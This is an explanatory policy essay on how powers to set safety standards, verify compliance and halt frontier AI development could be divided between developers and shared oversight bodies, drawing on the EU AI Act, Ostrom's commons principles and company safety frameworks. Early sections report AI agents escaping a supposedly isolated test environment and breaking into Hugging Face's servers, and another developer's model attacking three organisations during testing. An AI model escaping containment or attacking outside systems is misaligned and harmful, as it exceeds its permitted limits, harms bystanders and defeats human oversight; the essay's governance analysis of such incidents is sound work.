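# Dividing the powers to verify, halt and set standards among AI developers and a shared oversight body

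## The three powers and who holds them now

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each of these frontier developers largely decides for itself how safe a system has to be, whether it is that safe, and when work on it should stop. During 2026, politicians, researchers and several of the companies' own chief executives called for moving some of these decisions to a shared body. A shared body here means any institution, private or public, national or international, that has some authority over several developers. People who ask for "oversight" do not all want to move the same decision, so considering each decision separately makes their disagreements easier to follow.

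An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A developer produces a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numerical settings until it performs better on tasks the developer has chosen. During the run, the developer saves and tests intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Release is the point at which customers or the public get access. Internal use, by the company's own staff, starts earlier and can go on for a long time before outsiders hear of the model.

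A model can do damage in that earlier period. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, in what should have been an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Apollo Research, a group that tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the final checkpoint, shortly before release, could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants the deeper access it recommends, but the order of events supports the argument.

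A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking what a model can do to the safeguards the company must have in place. It sets capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or a halt are required. A threshold might be that a model can find and exploit an unknown software flaw without human help. The company writes the framework and, unless someone else has the authority and access to check, also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

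### Three decisions that can come apart

Standard-setting power is the authority to decide what developers must achieve, what level of risk is acceptable and which tests count. Verification power is the authority to obtain access and evidence, and to judge whether a developer meets a standard. Halt power is the authority to stop or suspend a developer's training, internal use or release of a model, and to decide when the developer may resume.

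The policy researcher Miles Brundage makes a similar division in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. He says that governing frontier AI takes an agreed account of what is safe enough, reasons for developers to comply, and proof that they do. His standards and evidence match the powers to set standards and to verify. His incentives include more than a halt, such as fines, insurance premiums and the conditions that governments attach to purchases. These make breaking a standard more expensive, but a rich enough developer may decide to pay. A halt deserves separate treatment because it removes that choice.

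Suppose a developer has trained a model and wants to sell it. A standards body has written a test in which the model gets 200 attempts to break into a replica of a well-defended company network, and it fails the test if it breaks in more than twice. A separate testing organisation runs the test, counts five break-ins and reports a failure, but has no authority to do more. A government agency, which neither wrote nor ran the test, reads the report and forbids the release until the developer has fixed the problem.

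Returning even one of these powers to the developer weakens the oversight. If the developer writes the test, it can raise the limit from two break-ins to ten, and the same five break-ins would count as a pass, even if the tester is honest. If the developer controls access, it can hand over a version whose safeguards refuse every request to attack a network. The tester then counts zero break-ins, and nobody outside learns what the model can do once a user gets round the safeguards. If only the developer can block the release, the report goes to executives who have promised customers a launch date, and they may well act on it, but nobody can make them do so.

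Whoever sets the standard also decides how much evidence is enough and whether doubt counts for or against the developer, because test results depend partly on luck. A model that succeeds in one attempt in a hundred on average would still break in five or more times in 200 attempts about one time in twenty. The agency's order covers only release, so the developer's staff may keep using the model internally, as they perhaps have for months. The order also leaves open who decides whether the repair is good enough, and that need not be the official who imposed the halt.

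### Why share them at all

People outside the company carry much of the risk. Economists call this an externality. The party that chooses the level of risk does not bear the whole loss, so it tends to accept more risk than the people exposed to it would. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test. California sued OpenAI in November, and its Attorney General's Office objected in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's unsafe experiments. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. By OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet tested the state's allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it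 out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it is also a reason for common rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that Anthropic had disclosed attacks by its own model on three organisations during testing.

Developers know their systems better than anyone else, which argues for leaving them a large part in designing tests and spotting trouble early. It also means that outsiders can judge very little without access. Anthropic accepts this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, and that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding and its own. But developers' knowledge has limits. Henna Virkkunen, the European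 Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Lisbon in November that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Competition also discourages developers from halting on their own. Suppose two developers both suspect that their current training runs are unsafe. If both pause for three months, neither falls behind the other. If only one pauses, its rival has three months to win customers and get ahead on the next model. Each therefore does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both might prefer a joint pause. A common standard can change this, but only if each believes that the other is complying. Brundage writes that suspicion between competitors is already leading to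 corner-cutting, though he names no instance. If he is right, verification would be useful to the developers themselves.

None of this shows that one overseer should hold all three powers. A single body can be wrong, and if it both writes and runs the tests, nobody else is in a position to notice. It can also fall under the influence of the industry it supervises (regulatory capture) or of the government of the day. The federal centre that tests AI models in the United States, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), shows how fragile such a body can be. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its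 staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closeness to the president could bring the centre money and attention, as some expect, and also lead to altered or muted findings, as critics fear.

A subtler form of industry capture occurs when rules meant to make AI safer become a barrier that only the largest companies can clear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff for a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. To guard against capture, Brundage proposes several independent sources of pressure, such as regulators, insurers, investors and large customers, so that the others still work if one is captured. This would make requirements somewhat less clear, because a developer may face conflicting demands.

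### The case for leaving safety with each company

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects most of this. *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he called safety an engineering problem rather than a legal one. He argued that people build the hardware and software that make up AI systems, so people and existing law can control them. He said a company that doubts the safety of its product should not release it, and one that feels it is losing control of development should pause and fix the problem. Business Today's *'If you're not confident... don't release it'* quotes him as saying, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." His reason is that market forces are already in place. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly argues that a lab that neglects alignment (getting models to do what their developers and users intend) will fall behind.

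There is a good argument for leaving these powers with the developers that does not depend on a dislike of rules. The people who built a system can usually repair it fastest. A certificate from a shared body may also let a company blame someone else when something goes wrong, an excuse it would not have without official approval. And existing law already covers some of the harm. California's suit, for example, relies on the state's public-nuisance and unfair-competition statutes, which are not specific to AI.

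A market disciplines a seller through its buyers, but Hugging Face was a bystander, and the July break-in happened during a test, before there was any product for a buyer to refuse. Huang's position extends beyond release. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) reports his view that labs which cannot control their systems should shut down. But under his scheme the lab judges whether it has control, and California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. The lawsuit came four months after the attack. Сизов notes that Nvidia earns more the faster its customers build, which is a reason to read Huang with care but doesn't prove him wrong. Huang's strongest point, that a developer must answer for its own systems, is compatible with giving someone else the power to check them.

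### The holders in December 2026

| Holder | Standard-setting | Verification | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Write their own safety frameworks | Test their own models; choose outside evaluators | Decide on training, internal use, release and restart |
| US government | Voluntary practices | Voluntary testing | No general statute; two ad hoc interventions in 2026 |
| European Commission | Oversees duties under the EU AI Act | May demand information and evaluate models | May restrict, withdraw or recall models; not yet used |
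| US states | Some require published frameworks and incident reports | Illinois requires independent audits from 2028 | California has asked a court for an order |
| Outside evaluators | No binding authority | Access on terms agreed with each developer | None |

Developers still hold the largest share of the three powers, even where they have accepted outside checks. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Each company hires its own auditor. Federal guidance of 16 October also leaves the decision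 to restart with developers. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the guidance as advising developers to start or resume training runs and evaluations only when leadership is satisfied.

The US government's position is not fully settled. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, so outsiders could not say what standard it contained. Yet the government intervened twice during the summer to restrict or delay access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Axios calls improvised regulation. Congress has not passed the bills that would formalize such a power.

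The European Commission has not yet used all its legal powers over AI models. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. So far it has sent requests for information, the earliest on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may open in December or January. Bloomberg also notes that the AI Act exempts research activities, which leaves some doubt about how far the Commission's powers apply to the stage at which the July attack occurred.

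American states have moved further than Congress on disclosure. According to Tam's *United States*, California has required large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut has chosen a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. In the California case, a judge, not the attorney general, will decide whether OpenAI must change its practices.

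Outside evaluators can now see more than they could a year ago, though the terms vary by company. Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's four assessors work within tighter limits. Many AI safety researchers say OpenAI's programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

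An evaluator who finds a fault still needs someone with the authority to act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), asks for a "clear allocation of responsibilities" so that outside evaluation does not become a checkbox exercise. Axios reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all favour independent testing before release but disagree on whether government should be the sole final referee. Allocating the powers to set standards, verify and halt therefore means specifying, for each power, who starts the process, who decides, who can overrule the decision and who reviews it afterwards.

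## Ways of sharing authority between developers and a common body

Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2020), political scientists who study how states share power with bodies above and below them, define authority as the competence to make binding decisions that people regard as legitimate. By this definition, an outside evaluator whose report a developer is free to ignore has influence but no authority. Five easily confused terms recur in proposals for dividing authority over AI. Delegation and concurrent powers describe who may use a particular power. Subsidiarity is a principle for deciding which level of authority should hold a power. Nested governance and polycentric governance describe whole systems.

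In delegation, the holder of a power lets someone else use it and can take it back. For example, the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The experts run the tests, but the Commission decides what to do about the results. When powers are concurrent, two bodies each hold the same power in their own right and can use it without the other's consent. California is suing OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the Commission could bring its own case about the same events even if California settled. Concurrent powers to halt favour caution, because a developer can go ahead only if none of the holders stops it.

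Subsidiarity places each decision at the lowest level able to make it adequately. If an agent breaks out of a test, the engineers on duty can shut it down in minutes and no outside body could, so the power to stop that run belongs with them. But a breakout could hurt people far beyond the company, which is a reason to decide at a higher level how much risk of one is acceptable. People who accept subsidiarity can still disagree about every case, because so much depends on what they think a developer can do adequately.

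In nested governance, smaller units govern themselves within rules and checks held by larger ones. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice writes its own safety framework, but the code prescribes what the framework must cover, and the code in turn operates under the AI Act. Polycentric governance has several decision-making centres that are formally independent but take account of one another. If they ignore one another, the system is fragmented rather than polycentric. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* applies the term "polycentric" to AI governance as a whole, because no single entity has ultimate authority over all the decisions. A developer in a nested system can find out who has final authority by going up a level, whereas a polycentric system may have no higher level.

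### General-purpose governments and single-task bodies

A shared body for AI would have to work alongside existing governments. Hooghe and Marks (2003), in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, distinguish two ways of spreading authority. Type I has only a few levels, such as town, region and country, and each deals with many subjects. Nobody belongs to two units at the same level, so the levels fit inside one another. In Type II, each body has a single task, there can be any number of bodies, and their memberships overlap. Most American special districts, which typically run one service such as water supply or fire protection, are Type II. The United States had 35,356 special districts in 2002.

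California, the United States and the EU are general-purpose governments with courts and elected members, and they can weigh AI safety against jobs or defence. A single-task body that only tested frontier models could hire specialists and change its methods without waiting for a legislature to act.

Dividing authority among more bodies makes coordination harder. Three bodies form three pairs that have to coordinate, and seven form 21. According to Hooghe and Marks, single-task bodies limit this problem by choosing tasks that barely affect one another. The powers over frontier AI are hard to separate this way because a tester cannot report a failure until someone has set a standard, and a halt usually depends on the tester's report. But closely linked bodies can still coordinate. The scholar Donald Chisholm, whose work Hooghe and Marks describe, found that the seven overlapping agencies running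 public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area in the late 1970s worked well together, partly through informal networks.

Single-task bodies can also be short-lived. Of 1,063 international governmental organisations that existed in 1981, only 723 still existed a decade later, while two-thirds of the American federal agencies of 1923 were still active after fifty years. A short life would be awkward for a body with the power to halt work, because a developer may need it months later to say whether work can resume. Hooghe and Marks add that single-task bodies generally operate within a framework of general-purpose government, which creates them and decides, for instance, whether they may levy taxes. A shared AI body would probably need similar support, at least from a court that could enforce its orders.

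### What Ostrom's resource users had in common

Developers could perhaps govern one another with little help from a higher authority. The best evidence that rivals sometimes manage this comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. She found groups that had looked after such resources for a very long time, although many scholars had assumed that users would ruin them unless a government or a private owner took over. In 1990 she set out eight design principles that these groups tended to share.

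In the lasting groups, users know who belongs and where the resource ends. Their rules suit local conditions, and each person's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute. Most people bound by the rules can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise with serious or repeated violations (graduated sanctions), and users can settle disputes quickly and inexpensively. Governments leave the users free to organise. Where the resource is part of something larger, such as a river that supplies several canals, users organise in layers, with each group running its own affairs inside a bigger unit. Ostrom called these layers nested enterprises.

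Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies to see how well the evidence supported the principles, and also coded 77 individual cases. A case supports a principle if the group succeeded with it or failed without it. For monitors who answer to users, supporting cases outnumber contrary ones by 11.7 to 1, the highest ratio. The ratio is 3.8 for having monitors at all, 2.3 for graduated sanctions and 2.0 for nesting, the lowest. Of the 20 failed groups with information on nesting, 13 had nesting.

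These are correlations, and some may be misleading. One study in the review found that Indian villages with forest guards had worse forests, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is already in trouble. Still, the correlation for accountable monitors is clear.

### Do the principles carry over to developers?

Cox and colleagues explain that clear boundaries make users bear the consequences of what they take. A fisher who takes too much, for example, leaves less to catch next season for himself and for the neighbours who could punish him. Frontier developers bear much less of the consequences of their actions, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A group of developers could follow all eight principles and stay stable for decades while passing its risks on to outsiders.

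*From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats Ostrom's principles as mechanisms that align individual interests with the group's. This reading fits fisheries reasonably well, because the people harmed are largely members of the group. For AI, the group would have to include the public. If the principles only align developers' interests with one another, the result may be closer to a cartel.

The best-supported principle, that monitors should answer to the people who use a resource, is also the easiest to misapply. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal. At Jylachitti, the villagers paid the guards and checked their work. At Dhulkhel, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no part in supervising them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much from the forest. Jylachitti's guards answered to the people who would lose the forest, so the equivalent for AI is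 an evaluator who answers to the people at risk, or to someone acting for them. A literal translation would instead make evaluators answer to developers, and the White House accord goes some way towards this by letting each company hire its own auditor.

Developers all depend on the same political tolerance, and any of them can use it up. An accident at one company can bring rules for all of them, so each has some reason to watch the others. But only accidents that become known have this effect, so developers have a reason to hide accidents as well as to prevent them.

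Graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeat offences, suit only some violations by AI developers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which applies Ostrom's principles to shared AI resources, finds them the least developed element and calls for enforcement that is not all or nothing. A small first penalty makes sense for a late incident report, but not for the release of a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because there may be no second offence to punish more heavily. A shared body would need both graduated penalties and an emergency stop it can use without first trying smaller penalties.

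Nesting is appealing because an outer layer can represent the people whom the inner one leaves out. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* makes nesting its main structural recommendation, with each layer supplying what the layer inside it lacks. The weak result in Cox and colleagues' data is a reason for caution. A layer above the developers will do little unless it has the access and authority to overrule them.

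### The argument over centralising

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of international agreements on trade, the environment and other matters to consider how much of this authority a single institution should hold. They treat centralisation as a spectrum, with world trade near the centralised end and environmental treaties near the other.

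One advantage of a central body is that it can cover a whole field with consistent rules. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-depleting chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so one environmental treaty worked against the aims of others for decades, and no institution had the authority to settle the conflict. By contrast, the World Trade Organization (WTO) has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules.

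A central body also requires fewer experts and delegates. When many institutions cover AI, each has to find its own machine-learning experts, and a small charity or a poor country has to send people to every institution's meetings.

However, central bodies take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Technology may advance in the meantime. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, recalls that the spread of generative AI in late 2022 largely took by surprise the EU officials and politicians who had been working on AI rules for years.

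Once built, a central body can be what Cihon and colleagues call "brittle", failing under pressures to which a looser system could adapt. It gives lobbyists a single target, and the failure of a flagship institution could discredit later attempts. Having many bodies does not reliably prevent capture either, since a rich company can send staff to every forum while its critics cannot. Strict requirements can also keep countries from joining. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The think tank Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model. If so, a world body strict enough to inspect models would lose one of the two leading AI powers.

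Forum shopping, which means choosing or creating the venue most likely to give the answer one wants, is easier when authority is scattered. Cihon and colleagues suggest that leading AI companies may already do it, since they joined an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but seemed to give UN meetings less priority. The tactic can also serve the public, as when campaigners against landmines left a stalled forum and got their ban through a new treaty. Cihon and colleagues therefore leave open whether forum shopping would help or harm AI governance overall. They mainly conclude that design details matter more than the degree of centralisation, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation.

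Most of their evidence comes from agreements among many states. A body that supervises half a dozen developers would have fewer parties to satisfy, at least if one government set it up, so the trade figures probably overstate the delay. The drawbacks also affect each power differently. Slowness harms standard-setting most, because tests go out of date with each generation of models. Duplicated effort is worst in verification, where experts are scarce. Forum shopping is most dangerous for halts, since a developer that one regulator has stopped may be able to continue elsewhere. So there is little reason to centralise all three powers to the same degree.

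### The EU AI Act as a working example

Schiff presents the AI Act as a centralised approach, in contrast to the American preference for leaving each sector to its own regulator. For the most capable models, enforcement is more centralised than standard-setting. The Act puts stricter duties on developers of general-purpose AI models (the kind behind products such as ChatGPT) that carry "systemic risk". It presumes such risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

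Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It sets no limit on how many break-ins may succeed in 200 attempts. A code of practice supplies more of the detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and close to 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society contributed. The final text was published in July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, then judged it adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules.

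Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Chatham House rightly describes the code as highly contested and non-binding, and so vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. But the underlying duties bind all developers, and one that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

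Under the safety and security chapter, the developer still makes most of the judgments. It writes a safety framework, defines its own levels of risk, tests the model against them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, but does not need the office's approval to release it.

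A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission may then investigate, but does not have to. The panel cannot demand documents from a developer itself and has to ask the Commission to do so.

The Commission has had its full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can require documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself, with access that may extend to source code. Chatham House's complaint that governments lack the legal authority to compel disclosure is out of date for the EU, though its point about scarce staff and computing power may still hold. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act words these measures as requests, but a developer that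 refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine developers for breaking the Act's duties, giving misleading information or denying access to a model.

National authorities have little direct power over the models and mainly supervise products built on them, such as a program that sorts job applications. If they cannot get the information they need about the underlying model, they can request it through the AI Office, and they can ask the Commission to use its powers. Where one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office can supervise the product too. The Act does not cover national security, which remains with the member states.

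| Level | Standard-setting | Verification | Halt and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes its safety framework and defines its own risk levels | Tests its models and reports to the AI Office | Decides on training, internal use and release |
| Experts who led the drafting of the code | Turned the Act's duties into a voluntary code | None | None |
| Scientific panel | Advises on evaluation methods | Sends alerts; may ask the Commission to request information | None |
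| Commission, through the AI Office | Assesses the code with the AI Board; can impose common rules if it is inadequate | Demands information; evaluates models or appoints experts to do so | Can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall, and can fine |
| National authorities | Member states sit on the AI Board | Supervise products built on models | Can take products off their markets, but not the models themselves |
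| EU Court of Justice | Interprets the Act | Reviews the Commission's decisions | Can cancel, reduce or increase fines |

On paper, the Commission's powers resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions, rising from information requests to recalls and heavy fines. By early December 2026, it had used only the mildest measures. It had not yet fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules, so nobody knows how it would use the stronger measures against a company that resisted.

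The largest gap in the design is that each developer defines its own limits on acceptable risk. Two developers can therefore sign the same code, find the same danger in their models and reach different decisions about release. The Commission can challenge either decision, but only case by case, and often after release.

Timing is another weakness. The Act's research exemption, in Article 2, covers testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest otherwise, since they treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether a test meant to be isolated counts as real-world testing once agents escape from it. The July attack also happened a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties had applied since August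 2025.

People outside the industry can complain about a model's developer only indirectly. Under Article 89 of the EU AI Act, companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer. A bystander would have to go to a national authority under Article 85, and that authority could then ask the Commission to act. This matters because, as the comparison with Ostrom's villages suggests, the people most likely to suffer from a failure have the best reason to watch for it.

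A halt under the Act would apply only to the EU market. The Commission could take a model off sale in all 27 member states while the developer went on training its successor in California. Article 93 also sets no test for lifting a restriction, so the Commission and the developer would have to work out the conditions for the model's return.

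## Who sets the safety standards

Setting a safety standard means deciding what outcome it should bring about, how much risk is acceptable, which test measures a model against that outcome, and what evidence counts as passing. The EU's code of practice lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Brundage wants standards to be detailed where companies need predictability and flexible elsewhere. Separating the four decisions makes it easier to see which parts should stay fixed and who should be able to change the rest.

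### Four decisions in one threshold

A threshold for help with biological weapons involves all four. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, contains two such thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. A higher one covers help with new weapons that could cause a catastrophe worse than past pandemics. A model that crosses a threshold is not ruled out, but Anthropic recommends that its developer should have to make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it.

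The desired outcome here is that the model doesn't make anyone much more likely to carry out a mass-casualty attack. A legislature is best placed to decide this because the decision is about which harms the public should be safe from, takes little knowledge of how models work, and can stand for years while the models change. A company may reasonably choose something narrower. Anthropic's policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival, and leaves the rest to the company's other policies. It probably wouldn't cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, though the people who run those servers might want a standard that does.

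Almost any capable model adds some risk, so the next decision is how much to accept. Suppose specialists put the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people at 1 in 1,000, and a new model would raise it to 1.1 in 1,000. The model would add 100 expected deaths a year. Whether its benefits to medicine justify that is a political judgment. A developer is badly placed to make it, partly because other people bear the risk and partly because the developer controls only its own share. If five developers each add the same amount, the total risk rises by half, even though none of them chose that. A legislature should therefore set the overall limit, or at least name a shared body that must set and publish one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, now make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

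Specialists need to choose the test and revise it often, so it is poorly suited to being set by statute. A shared body should choose it with developers' help. Possible tests range from a written virology exam to a trial in which some volunteers can use the model and others can use only a search engine.

Suppose a shared body runs such a trial with 80 volunteers, who attempt a harmless stand-in for one step of the work. Eight of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with four of the 40 without it. The model may have doubled the success rate, but chance alone would put eight or more of the twelve successes in the group with the model about one time in six. The model therefore fails if the developer has to show that it gives no help, but passes if the shared body has to show that it does. The legislature should decide who carries that burden of proof. The shared body can then work out how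 many volunteers a trial needs, and the developer's role is to supply evidence.

Small changes in wording can also move a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reworded the higher threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its change log. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the new wording.

| Element | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
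| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much help | The model significantly helps the team make or obtain the weapon and use it | The model can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |
| Harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
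| Point of comparison | None given | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The revision made the threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another. A model that helped with a weapon as bad as COVID-19, but no worse, could cross only the July threshold. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing a leading specialist might cross only the February one. The new wording is an improvement because it is more precise, but Anthropic still set the threshold for its own models.

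### Where standards come from now

Companies readily agree on standards that make their products work together, such as a common railway gauge. Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that a standard that protects outsiders usually needs pressure from law, customers or reputation. Most AI safety standards protect outsiders, and for now most of the pressure for them comes from the developers themselves.

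Companies' own safety frameworks are the quickest standards to write and change. In a review of its first two and a half years with a framework, Anthropic (2026) says the framework prompted it to build better classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and California, New York and the EU later began to require them. The main weakness of these frameworks is that the company writing one also pays for every safeguard in it.

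The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, pools what its members learn and publishes technical reports and best practices. Brundage thinks a body of this kind could keep standards close to daily practice. Roberts and Ziosi find that industry consortia move faster than traditional standards organisations and work more closely with developers. That closeness is a reason to let the forum develop test methods but not decide how much risk is acceptable, because its members share an interest in a level they can all afford to meet and the public has no vote.

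Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States, combine technical staff with a public mandate. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares several ways they could set standards together. It rates a group of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a worldwide group the other way round. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. The paper suggests the like-minded group for safety thresholds, but thresholds need legitimacy most because they include a decision about acceptable risk. The problem eases if legislatures decide the acceptable risk and the institutes concentrate on the tests. An institute still depends on its government, as CAISI's small budget and informal ties to the White House show.

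The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a private organisation of national standards bodies. Together with a sister organisation for electrical technology, it runs a committee on AI with 45 participating countries, each with one vote. Its procedures are well established, and governments often write its standards into law, which turns voluntary guidance into a duty. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found four main difficulties:

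- An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. Committees typically revise one only every five years, although they can start sooner.
- Few companies adopt the AI standards. A certificate may also lose its value soon after a developer gets it, because the model keeps changing.
- Large technology companies have far more time for the work. One interviewee contrasted industry representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. Some companies also place experts on several national committees and so influence more than one vote.
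- Technical committees are uncomfortable with questions of value. An American rule of thumb for fair hiring, for instance, would be illegal to apply in Britain, according to one participant.

Roberts and Ziosi studied standards for fairness and bias in language models, so their findings on values may apply only loosely to weapons, but the timetable and voting rules are the same for every subject. Interviewees said that some frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the process and preferred faster forums. ISO also charges for most of its standards, which makes them harder for the public to check.

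Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO should deal with settled problems and leave the newest ones to consortia and government institutes. For example, ISO could specify how a developer keeps records and manages risk, while an institute specifies this year's test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon. An AI standard needs this further layer of detail, which someone can change quickly, whereas a standard for the dimensions of shipping containers does not.

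### When companies revise their own standards

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. As quoted by PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The pledge covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

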